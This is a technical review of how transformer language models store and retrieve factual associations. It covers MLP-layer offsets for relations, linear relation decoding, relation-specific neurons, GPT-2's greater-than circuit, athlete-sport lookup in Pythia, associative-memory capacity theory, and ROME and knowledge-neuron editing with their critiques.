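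The results are weaker in GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The intervention also worked well for uppercasing there, but it had a smaller effect on past tense and only a slightly positive one on capitals. Either GPT-J retrieves capitals less uniformly, or the intervention has to be applied at different layers there. The evidence for an MLP offset for capitals therefore comes mostly from GPT-2 Medium.

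A vector for the relation can steer GPT-J, but it comes from attention heads. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) uses the prompt "When you think of Netherlands,", which GPT-J normally continues with tulips and windmills. With the country-capital vector added, it continues with "you think of Amsterdam". Projected onto the vocabulary, this vector promotes Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, as expected of an offset common to all countries. The English-to-French vector promotes only meaningless fragments, yet with it GPT-J completes 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours". That vector must therefore act mainly through later layers rather than by directly raising the logits of French words. Some of what looks like an MLP layer applying a relation could thus be a response to a signal from attention.

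### What the failures mean for a shared offset

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the source of the word-vector analogies, used a rule that transformers don't have. After computing Paris − France + Italy, it left the words of the question out of the search for the nearest vector, so "Italy" could never be the answer. In a transformer the country stays in the running. If $x$ is the stream without the inserted vectors and $v$ is their sum, the capital overtakes the country only if

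$$v \cdot (u_{\text{capital}} - u_{\text{country}}) > x \cdot (u_{\text{country}} - u_{\text{capital}}),$$

leaving aside how later attention layers respond. An offset in exactly the right direction still fails if the country's lead is too large. The many cases in which the country stayed on top are therefore compatible with a shared offset, especially where the capital rose in rank.

The answer "Vienna" for Armenia is harder to reconcile with a shared offset. With such an offset, the residual stream determines which capital is chosen, so the stream must have been at least as close to "Vienna" as to "Yerevan", unless the saved vector had a part specific to Poland that favoured a Central European city. If GPT-2 Medium can give "Yerevan" when prompted normally, it must store that pair by some other means. Merullo and colleagues suspect that it can't, because the model may have only weak associations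 for countries that its training text rarely mentions. In that case, the failure isn't evidence about the mechanism.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives this some indirect support. In GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data are public, a linear map from subject to object was very likely to fit a relation once its subjects and objects appeared together often enough in the training data, even early in training. But the study averaged over each relation, so we can't draw conclusions from it about Armenia in particular. A better test of the offset would use only countries whose capitals the model knows, and compare common ones with rare ones.

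The clearest case for pair-by-pair storage involves tokenization. GPT-2 has a single token for "purple" but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". To capitalise the word, the model must map "purple" to "Pur", which also begins many other words. There is no reason for the vectors of such a pair to differ by the usual offset. Merullo and colleagues compared 100 words that remain a single token when capitalised with 100 that split into several, and the transplant was much less effective for the second group. To capitalise "purple" correctly, a model would have to learn that pair separately.

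Relations that aren't one-to-one also seem to need another mechanism. GPT-2 Medium named a country's official language correctly 71.2% of the time and a person's nationality 73.2% of the time, so it has this knowledge. Yet "Argentina" barely rose in the logit lens before "Spanish" appeared. The same was true when the model named what kind of animal something is, such as an anaconda. Among other one-to-one relations, the input word did appear for adjectives and their "un-" opposites, but only some of the time for plural nouns. These results come from the logit lens pattern, not from failed transplants. They show that the model doesn't first bring the country to the top, but they don't show whether the language comes from a late MLP layer, an earlier one at the country's own position, or attention.

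For capitals in GPT-2 Medium, a substantial part of the late MLP output works for many countries. Another part may be specific to Poland. To look for it, one could track the rank of "Warsaw" during the transplant, or replace the Poland vector with an average over many countries and measure how much the success rate improves.

### Recall from training and copying from the prompt

If late MLP layers supply relations that the model learned in training, they should matter less when the answer is already in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues tested this by changing one character in the coloured-objects prompts. When the worked example ends in "Silver", the model has to turn "brown" into "Brown". When it ends in "silver", the model can copy "brown". They then removed larger and larger groups of MLP layers, starting from the top of the model.

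As MLP layers were removed, accuracy fell much faster on the version that requires a change than on the copying version. Removing 24 of BLOOM's MLP layers, which together hold 39 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on the copying version and by 73 points, to 1%, on the other. All six models showed the same trend.

Removing so many layers puts a model far outside its normal range, but this is less of a concern here than usual because both versions of the task undergo the same ablation. If the damage were general, copying accuracy should have fallen too. However, accuracy could understate the damage to copying, because the model may start with a larger margin for the copied word, and the same drop in logit difference would then change fewer answers.

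Turning "brown" into "Brown" is also very different from knowing a fact about the world. The trend was the same for capitals, but the copying version of that task is far easier than the original because it begins with a text that states "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". The lens shows that the model also processes the copying version differently, with "Warsaw" already the top token at layer 16 and "Poland" never ranking first.

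### Can one linear map replace the layers in between?

A shared offset is the simplest member of a wider family. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether a matrix together with an offset can take a subject to its object. Their map starts from $s$, the residual stream at the last token of the subject in some middle layer. It ends at the final-layer stream at the last position, from which the model predicts the object:

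$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b.$$

A matrix can handle relations in which several subjects share an object, because unlike an offset, it can map different vectors to the same one. Suppose the stream has two entries, the first representing a country's language and the second everything else, with Germany at (3, 1) and Austria at (3, −2). A matrix that keeps the first entry and sets the second to zero sends both countries to (3, 0).

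Hernandez and colleagues compute $W$ from the model's derivatives instead of training it. They take the matrix of derivatives of the model's output with respect to $s$, which describes how small changes in the subject's representation affect the prediction, and average it over eight examples. Such a matrix exists for any smooth function, as *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) notes, so the evidence for linearity comes from testing the map on subjects that weren't used to estimate it.

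The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and counted only facts that the model gets right. The map's faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which it predicts the same first token as the model. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half the relations.

| Relation | Faithfulness of the linear map in GPT-J |
|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% |
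| Person to sport | 78–81% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% |
| Company to chief executive | below 6% |

The ranges come from different wordings of the prompt. GPT-J named the chief executives of 69 companies correctly, so the result in the last row isn't due to a gap in its knowledge. The relations with the worst fit tend to have names of people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for a linear code at a single layer. One would most expect the model to store these relations as separate pairs, because a company's other attributes don't predict its chief executive's name.

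The result for capitals is much better than the 21.3% from the transplant, but the two aren't comparable. Hernandez and colleagues used 24 countries, eight of them for the estimate, whereas Merullo and colleagues used 248 countries and territories. The list of 24 presumably contains few obscure countries.

They also tried replacing the matrix with an offset alone, the average difference between $o$ (the final-layer stream) and $s$. It did much worse than the full map for every category of relation. This rules out a shared offset for the whole route from the subject to the prediction, but the late MLP layers could still apply one. The whole route includes the step where attention moves information about the country to the last position, which can change how the model represents the country. The transplant begins after that step, when "China" is already the top prediction.

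To test whether the model relies on the directions in the map, they inverted the map. For a prompt about one country, they calculated the change in $s$ that should produce another country's capital, then made that change while the model ran. The new capital became the top prediction in 92–94% of cases. Across all relations, the edits succeeded 81% of the time on average, compared with an average faithfulness of 59%. So an edit can succeed even where the map predicts the model's own answers poorly.

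The model isn't really linear, even for capitals. Going from one country's representation to another's changed the output about 4.2 times as much as $W$ predicts. The factor $\beta$ (2.25 for GPT-J) is meant to compensate for this discrepancy, part of which may come from normalisation. The map captures the direction of the change much better than its size.

The linear map stands in for all the attention and MLP layers after the middle of the model, so we can't use it to separate their contributions. Faithfulness was much lower when Hernandez and colleagues applied their method to the subject's raw embedding, so earlier layers must add something to the subject's representation first. A good linear map is compatible with those earlier MLP layers storing each country-capital pair separately, because they could look up "Beijing" and write it into the residual stream at "China" for a later linear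 step to read out.

Some evidence supports this. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports that linear probes could predict the answer's unembedding vector from the subject's representation, for subjects that weren't in the probes' training data. The mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films. Probes can pick up information that the model never uses, but Hernandez and colleagues found a related result without training a probe. They repeated the false statement "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice before asking again, which leads GPT-J to answer "Oslo". On about 12,000 such prompts, the model gave the true answer 2% of the time, while their maps, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave it 54% of the time.

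A map that fits one relation may also fit others. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied maps estimated for one relation to the subjects of other relations. Several worked more than 70% of the time on a relation they weren't estimated for. For example, the map from an occupation to its stereotypical gender has the same function as the map for university degrees. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties such as "country of X", whether X is a city or a dish.

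This overlap allows the matrices to be compressed heavily. The 47 matrices for GPT-J have about 788 million entries in total. Christ and colleagues trained a replacement with under a million parameters that reproduced the facts more accurately than the original method, but that comparison used facts from the training set. On new subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, the replacement scored 42%, against 30% for always guessing the most common answer. Much of its advantage on the original facts may therefore come from having memorised them.

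### Neurons that belong to a relation

If an MLP layer has a component for "capital of" that doesn't depend on the country, some neurons should respond to the relation whatever the subject. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for such neurons in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, using 12 relations such as company to headquarters and star to constellation. For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their average activation over a prompt distinguished that relation's prompts from others, and kept the top 3,000. Most of these were in the middle layers.

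They define "neuron" more broadly than this report does, counting each entry of the gate projection, the input projection and the layer's final output separately. A layer of the 7B model has 11,008 neurons in the usual sense but 26,112 in theirs, of which 4,096 are entries of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. The 3,000 they selected are about 0.4% of the model's total.

Setting the selected values to zero clearly lowered accuracy for most relations, including on 50 held-out facts about subjects that hadn't appeared in the search. Zeroing 3,000 random values made little difference. The drop on held-out facts is hard to explain if the model stores every pair in its own neurons, because neurons found with some subjects should then be irrelevant to others.

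Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to the relation and not to particular entities, but only the subjects in the held-out facts were new. A relation like landmark to continent has a handful of possible answers, so the held-out facts must share objects with the facts used in the search. Neurons that promote "Europe" or "Asia" would therefore pass the test too. Consistent with this, zeroing just 50 neurons reduced accuracy for stars and constellations from 80% to 50%, and Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer distinct objects may depend on fewer neurons.

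All prompts for a relation use similar templates, so the neurons might merely detect the wording. To test this, Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had found with English prompts and measured accuracy on held-out questions translated into five languages. Accuracy fell in nearly every language, so the neurons can't depend only on the English words.

The ablations also show that a relation is spread unevenly over neurons. Accuracy fell to zero for only one relation, landmark to country in the 13B model. With 50,000 neurons zeroed, the 7B model still answered about 20% of questions about a person's occupation correctly. Facts that the models still got right after 3,000 neurons were removed generally appeared more often in a large public text collection than those they no longer got right, though the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model.

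Liu and colleagues then took facts that the 7B model got right with 1,000 neurons zeroed but wrong with 3,000 zeroed. If the additional 2,000 neurons had stored those facts, zeroing them alone should have caused the same errors. It did so for only 25 of 103 facts (summed from their counts for the 12 relations). Most of the errors appeared only when both groups were zeroed, and this redundancy makes single-neuron ablations hard to interpret.

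Relations also share neurons. The father and mother relations have 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, which is unsurprising because they share many subjects. Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes made the model worse at an apparently unrelated relation, and sometimes better. For instance, zeroing the neurons for constellations also affected the model's performance on the continents of landmarks, perhaps because both relations involve location.

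In newer models too, an operation that seems the same across relations, such as negation, can rely on largely different neurons for different relations. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) identifies neurons that help change the answer when a question contains a negation. In Gemma 3 4B, restoring 256 of them shifted the log-probability gap back towards the original answer by 22.0%, while restoring random neurons had no such effect. When the study selected the 256 most important neurons for each relation separately, on average only 21.5% of them (about 55) were also in the overall top 256.

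### From one year to all later years

Some triggers have many correct targets. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any number from 33 to 99 makes sense. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 small favours these numbers. They scored the model by the total probability of all two-digit numbers above the start year's last two digits, minus the total for the rest. The model did well, averaging 81.7%.

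To find the components responsible, they path patched the direct route from each attention head and MLP layer to the logits, using a second prompt whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 then promotes years after 01, which makes wrong answers such as 15 more likely. The largest effects came from MLP layers 8 to 11, the last four in the model, and from one attention head in layer 9.

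By patching longer paths, Hanna and colleagues found several heads in layers 5 to 9 that bring the start year to these MLP layers. The MLP layers also depend on one another. Patching the direct path and the paths through later MLP layers separately shows how their roles differ:

| MLP layer | Drop in score from patching the direct path | Drop from patching paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
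| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can affect the logits only directly. Projecting the layers' outputs onto the vocabulary gives results consistent with this division. The outputs of layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of years after the start year, and layer 11 raises those of roughly the first 50 such years. Layer 8's output mainly singles out the start year. Measuring only layer 8's direct contribution would badly understate its importance.

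As a check, the model was run with the 01 prompt given to everything outside the circuit, and it kept 89.5% of its original score. When only the circuit received the 01 prompt, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model gave more probability to years that were too early than to correct ones.

A shared offset can't explain this relation, because it could favour late years in general but couldn't move the boundary between right and wrong answers with the start year. If layer 10 wrote the same vector for 1732 and 1701, swapping one for the other would have no effect, but the swap removed more than half of the score. With capitals, by contrast, the vector for Poland was still useful for China.

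No single neuron in layer 10 can apply the relation alone either. The start year changes a neuron's activation but not its write vector, so the neuron always promotes the same years in the same proportions, and only the strength varies.

Several neurons together can produce a boundary that moves with the start year. Suppose there are three start years (30, 50 and 70) and three end years (40, 60 and 80). One neuron is active for every start year and promotes 80, another is active for 30 and 50 and promotes 60, and a third is active only for 30 and promotes 40. Their sum promotes exactly the end years that come after the start year.

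Hanna and colleagues patched the direct path of each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons, and most had almost no effect. The ten most important, added together, gave a rough greater-than pattern, and using the top 100 or 200 made its boundary sharper. When they repeated the analysis of the top ten using the change in logits under path patching, which accounts for normalisation, they found the same patterns as with vocabulary projection.

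It is less clear whether these neurons compare numbers or retrieve memorised lists of later years. The streams entering the MLP layers are arranged in order of the start year, as expected if the model represented years by their size. But removing the dimensions that show this order barely changed performance. Even removing everything about the year that a linear probe could read from the heads' output lowered the score only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

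The circuit also works for some other prompts, such as a price that "ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17". Given a war that "ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a later year. Given "1732 is smaller than 17", it doesn't use the circuit and repeats 32. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic. A lookup table would account for these results if attention heads activated it in the right kind of sentence and sometimes in the wrong kind.

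## How do MLP layers get from a name to facts about it?

GPT-2 has a single token for "Poland", so training can attach information to that token's embedding. Most people's names take several tokens, and each token alone reveals little about the person. "Michael" is the first name of thousands of people, and "Jordan" is also a country. A model has to combine the two before it can retrieve anything about the basketball player Michael Jordan. An MLP layer sees only one position, so attention must first move information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan".

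For a neuron to pick out specific full names, an earlier step must respond to the combination of tokens instead of to each token separately, because adding the two tokens' vectors together isn't enough. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a neuron that should activate for the basketball players Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. Suppose the neuron's input is a number for the first name plus a number for the surname, and each player's name gives an input of 3. "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" use the same four numbers, so their two inputs also add up to 6, and at least one of them must be 3 or more. The neuron therefore activates for at least one wrong name.

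### Enrichment at the name, extraction at the end

Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined what the residual stream represents at the last token of a name by applying the unembedding there and reading off the top 50 tokens. At layer 40 of the largest GPT-2, the tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". To score such lists automatically, they collected the less common words from Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and counted how many of the 50 tokens were among them. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, far higher than at other positions. The average of the name's raw token embeddings scored only 4.1%. The researchers call this build-up of related information subject enrichment.

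Next they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last token of the name. Removing early MLP outputs lowered the score at layer 40 by about 88% on average, whereas removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The early MLP layers thus seem to supply most of the related words. But part of the drop may occur simply because the model no longer represents which name it was given, since later layers rely on MLP0 for the identity of the current token.

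Blocking attention from the last position to the words outside the name cut the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. The critical layers for this were lower than those for blocking attention to the name, so the last position can already represent which attribute is needed when information about the name arrives.

To find out what extracts the attribute, the researchers projected each layer's output at the last position onto the vocabulary. The model's final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's output for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer's average rank at the name's position was about 1,000, so the attention layers don't just copy the most prominent word from there. They also depend on enrichment, since extraction became up to 50% less frequent when they received the name's representation from an early layer.

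Attention heads may also store some of the facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, at least one head's weights mapped a token of the name to a top-ten list that included the right attribute. This test is only an approximation because it used raw token embeddings, while the heads normally receive enriched representations. Still, it is evidence that the MLP layers don't hold all the factual knowledge.

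### Reducing the athlete task to five MLP layers

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how early MLP layers perform the lookup. They studied how the open model Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt contained one worked example about golf and then asked about an athlete. The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They acknowledge that some of these may have been lucky guesses.

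They began at the output. Path patching revealed a small number of attention heads with a large direct effect on the choice of sport, most of which attend from the last position to the last token of the name. Head 20 in layer 16 was the most important. Multiplying its weights by the unembedding vectors for the three sports gives a linear classifier, which can read the sport from the residual stream at the name. The team then removed more and more of the model and checked how often the right sport came out:

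| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full model | 100% |
| The classifier in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| The classifier applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| As above, with no text before the name and no attention from layer 2 on | 85% |
| As above, but with more MLP layers before the classifier | up to 94% |

Removing the text before the name made little difference, so the model looks up an athlete's sport even without a preceding question about it. This fits the enrichment account, in which the attributes are already present when the model uses the question to select one.

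The circuit is even simpler for two-token names. Attention in the first two layers copies the first name to the surname's position, and MLP0 acts as a second embedding. Fixing the attention weights at their averages and ablating MLP1 makes the residual stream entering layer 2 the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the surname and a constant. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a representation from which a linear classifier can identify the athlete's sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

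These layers are sufficient for most athletes under mean ablation, but not in the later test by Miller and colleagues, which used activations from an athlete who plays another sport.

### One step or hash and lookup

The Google DeepMind team tested two hypotheses about what happens inside the five layers. Under the first, which they call single-step detokenization, individual neurons detect complete names. A neuron can do this by computing

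$$\text{ReLU}(\text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1),$$

which is 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. To save neurons, each name could activate several of them and each neuron could respond to several names. But every neuron would work directly from the raw tokens, and would write out everything the model knows about the athlete.

If that were so, the five layers would work in parallel, and none would depend on another's output. The team replaced the signal from each MLP layer to each later one with its average, leaving the route to the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they ablated the paths from layer 2. This isn't decisive on its own, because layer 2 might merely transform the token vectors in some fixed way that later layers depend on, and mean ablation would disrupt that too.

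The team also tested the prediction that the same neurons matter for all facts about one person. They ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year he entered the NBA draft and the year of an Olympics he played in, perhaps because both answers are years.

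A third test measured where the combining takes place. For any quantity $E$ in the model, such as a neuron's activation, they calculated

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael, other surname}) - E(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + E(\text{neither}).$$

A neuron that only adds evidence from the two tokens might have the values 2, 1, 1 and 0, which give 0. A neuron that activates only for the full name might have 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give 1. Among the neurons that feed the important attention head, the neuron's own nonlinearity typically accounted for only about 23% of this excess. The rest was already present in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have done most of the combining. The team made many subjective choices in designing this test and advises against relying on it too heavily, but all three results are evidence against the one-step hypothesis.

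The second hypothesis is that earlier layers turn each name into a hash, a vector nearly orthogonal to the vectors of all other names, including those that share a token with it. Neurons in later layers could then look up the sport. For example, a baseball neuron's read vector could be the sum of the hashes of all baseball players. This would avoid the problem with Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan, because their hashes would be nearly orthogonal to those of the real players.

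In its strict form, this hypothesis predicts that the hashing layers contain no readable information about the sport, since a hash does not depend on what a name means. The team trained linear classifiers to predict the sport, using 80% of the names for training and the rest for testing. Accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger rise between layers 4 and 5. The strict form also predicts that the hashing layers process known and unknown names alike, but MLP outputs were larger for known names. These results rule out a clean division between hashing and lookup.

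The evidence does not rule out a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which early layers mostly hash but also add some information about the sport. If a layer only added up the tokens' contributions, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLP layers were 60–70% of the way to breaking this equality completely. Hashing would break it, but almost any nonlinear layer would do so to some extent, so the result only weakly supports the hypothesis. The team considers the weaker version extremely hard to falsify.

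They did find one neuron that looks like part of a lookup. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 activates more for a randomly chosen baseball player than for another athlete about 89% of the time. Mean ablation of this neuron raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the prediction depends on it. Its read and write vectors point in similar directions, which suggests it partly amplifies information that earlier layers have already computed. When the team removed the relevant directions from its input, this rate fell only from 89% to 83%, so the neuron does more than amplify. It also responds to "External" in "External Links", so it doesn't represent only baseball.

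The team stopped there and judged that they had mostly failed at their ambitious goal of explaining the lookup. In hindsight, this didn't surprise them, because an athlete's sport is close to arbitrary given the name. When a task follows a rule, the intermediate layers may represent steps that researchers can look for, but there may be no meaningful steps to find when a model has memorised unrelated pairs, since training can spread the pairs over the neurons in any way that works. The team also had only 1,500 facts with which to explain five layers of about 10,000 neurons each. They recommend treating the early MLP layers as a lookup table for multi-token names and studying its output.

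### Storing pairs as a sum of outer products

The theory of associative memory shows how a layer can store many pairs without giving any of them its own neuron. The simplest version is a single matrix. To store a key vector $k_i$ with a value vector $v_i$, one forms the outer product $v_i k_i^\top$, and the memory is the sum of these products:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top, \qquad W k = \sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot k).$$

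Multiplying the memory by a key returns all the stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the one supplied.

Take two athletes, Michael Jordan with the key (1, 0) and the baseball player George Brett with the key (0.6, 0.8). The value for basketball is (1, 0) and the value for baseball is (0, 1). Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

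Jordan's key returns (1, 0.6), and Brett's returns (0.6, 1). The 0.6 is interference caused by the overlap between the keys. The right sport still scores higher in both cases, which is enough if the model then picks the highest-scoring token.

With $d$ dimensions, only $d$ keys can be exactly orthogonal, but many more pairs fit if some interference is acceptable. Nichani, Lee and Bietti prove in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that a $d \times d$ matrix can store close to $d^2$ pairs with random keys and values. A rough calculation shows where the $d^2$ comes from. The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so each unrelated pair changes a given score by about $1/\sqrt{d} \times 1/\sqrt{d} = 1/d$. The signs are random, so $N$ of these changes add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which is small compared with the right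 answer's score of 1 as long as $N$ is well below $d^2$. With 1,000 dimensions, the limit rises from 1,000 pairs to on the order of a million, before logarithmic factors reduce it.

The proof assumes that every key has a different answer. If many keys share an answer, as with the 1,500 athletes and three sports, the capacity of a single matrix can fall to about $d$.

### How much an MLP layer can store

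An MLP layer has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, which can reduce the interference. In the construction of Nichani and colleagues, the read vectors are random and each write vector is a weighted sum of all the stored values. With enough neurons, the output is approximately

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i \cdot k)^p .$$

Raising the match to the power $p$ leaves a perfect match at 1 and shrinks partial ones. In the example with two athletes, $p = 3$ would reduce the interference from 0.6 to about 0.22. Nichani and colleagues prove that a layer with $m$ neurons can store a number of pairs roughly proportional to $md$, which is half its number of weights. No method can do much better, because storing $N$ arbitrary choices among $M$ answers takes about $N \log M$ bits. Nichani and colleagues also trained small memories of both kinds, and the number of pairs stored with at least 99% accuracy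 grew as the theory predicts.

In this construction, every neuron's write vector contains a piece of every stored answer, and only the sum of the neurons' outputs gives the right one. Attempts to explain such a layer neuron by neuron would fail, much as they did for the athlete layers. But the theorem shows only that such a memory is possible and efficient. Nichani and colleagues leave open how far large models work this way, and the baseball neuron suggests that real layers aren't quite so uniform.

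*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses a much more readable memory. Its embeddings are orthogonal, and each combination of a subject and a possible answer gets three neurons of its own. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, and eight possible answers per relation, that makes 3 × 32 × 256 = 24,576 neurons for 1,024 facts. The design is very wasteful, even though it can also recover the subject or the relation from the other two parts of a fact. The paper notes that non-orthogonal embeddings would allow the near-linear efficiency that Nichani and colleagues proved, so there is little reason to expect a model that must store many facts to keep them in separate neurons.

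Nichani and colleagues also studied a whole transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer. The model must find a subject and a relation hidden among noise tokens and produce the matching answer. In one solution, attention finds the two relevant tokens and adds their vectors, and the MLP layer maps the sum to the answer. In another, the attention heads' weights hold the facts and the model needs no MLP layer. Either layer can store all the facts if it has enough parameters. In trained models, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total parameter count, and MLP parameters could largely replace attention parameters, although attention still needed a minimum size to pick out the relevant tokens. The task therefore doesn't determine where a model stores the facts, so researchers have to check each model.

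### Causal tracing and editing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to explain how MLP layers get from a name to facts about it, and it offers two kinds of evidence. The first is causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject's embeddings and then restores some of the activations from the clean run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

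To check whether the effect passes through MLP layers, they restored the stream at a low layer but held the MLP outputs at the same token at their corrupted values. The restoration lost its effect, whereas holding the attention outputs fixed made much less difference. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve the facts about a subject and that attention later copies them to the last position. However, Zhang and Nanda's comparison with swapped names showed that the peak at the middle MLP layers depends on the noise.

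Their second kind of evidence comes from changing the weights. They treat the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory, whose key is the vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject and whose value is the layer's output. For a new fact, they take the subject's key $k_*$ and use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), then changes the matrix $W$ to

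$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the keys of other text. The edited matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$, and $C^{-1}$ steers the change away from directions that other keys use.

In the example with two athletes, suppose we want Brett's key to return (1, 0), for basketball, instead of (0.6, 1). If $C$ is built from the two keys, the formula gives

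$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.6 & -0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

Brett's key now returns (1, 0), and Jordan's still returns (1, 0.6). A real layer stores too many keys to keep what every other key returns exactly the same, so the method only minimises the total change.

Meng and colleagues tested the edits on 7,500 false statements with GPT-2 XL:

| Editing method | New answer more likely than the true one | Same, after rewording | True answer still preferred for similar subjects |
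|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME was the only method Meng and colleagues tested whose edits carried over to new wordings without spreading to similar subjects. Its edits generalised best around layer 18, at the last token of the subject, close to where tracing had peaked. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

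### Whether a successful edit locates a fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues disputed that step in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that tracing doesn't predict which layer is best to edit, and that researchers can change a fact by editing weights where tracing doesn't locate it. They argue that a successful edit at the traced layer doesn't show that editing there is necessary or works better than editing elsewhere.

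An edit could change a model's answer even if it is made in the wrong place. Suppose one layer adds 4 to the logit of "Ottawa" after a question about Canada's capital. An edit that makes another layer add 6 to the logit of "Rome" changes the answer, but the first layer still adds 4 to "Ottawa". ROME chooses $v_*$ to produce the new answer, so it can override a stored fact even when it edits a different layer from the one that stores it.

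The original paper partly answers this objection. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact, so they would expect edits to work at several layers. But if that is true, adding a new fact to one of these layers doesn't show which layer held the old one. Their experiment with fixed MLP outputs is better evidence for the role of MLP layers, because it concerns the model's own computation.

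### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Dai, Dong and colleagues had made a more specific claim in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). They argued that a handful of MLP neurons express a given fact. They worked with BERT, a model that fills in blanks instead of continuing text. For each neuron, they calculated

$$\text{score}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma a_i)}{\partial a_i}\, d\gamma ,$$

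where $a_i$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(\gamma a_i)$ is the probability of the right answer when the activation is scaled by $\gamma$. Since only one neuron changes, the integral equals $P(a_i) - P(0)$, the drop in probability from setting that neuron to zero. The method then keeps neurons that score highly across many wordings of a fact. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the fact, and amplifying them raised it.

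In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, one neuron in layer 9 turned up in every search for "these" and "those", and one in layer 10 turned up in 93% of the searches for "this". Zeroing the layer 9 neuron made plural words such as "both" and "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but often comes before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons capture which words tend to occur together, and that this falls short of knowledge.

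They also found that the edits rarely change what the model answers. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and others in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the desired answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Finding only a few neurons isn't strong evidence for localisation either, because the search adjusts its threshold until two to five neurons remain.

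Dai and colleagues could reply that other neurons may hold the same information. Such redundancy can hide a neuron's role in an ablation, and they acknowledge that the interactions between knowledge neurons remain underexplored. Redundancy would explain why the model still gives the answers, but it would also mean that the selected neurons aren't the only place where the model stores the fact.

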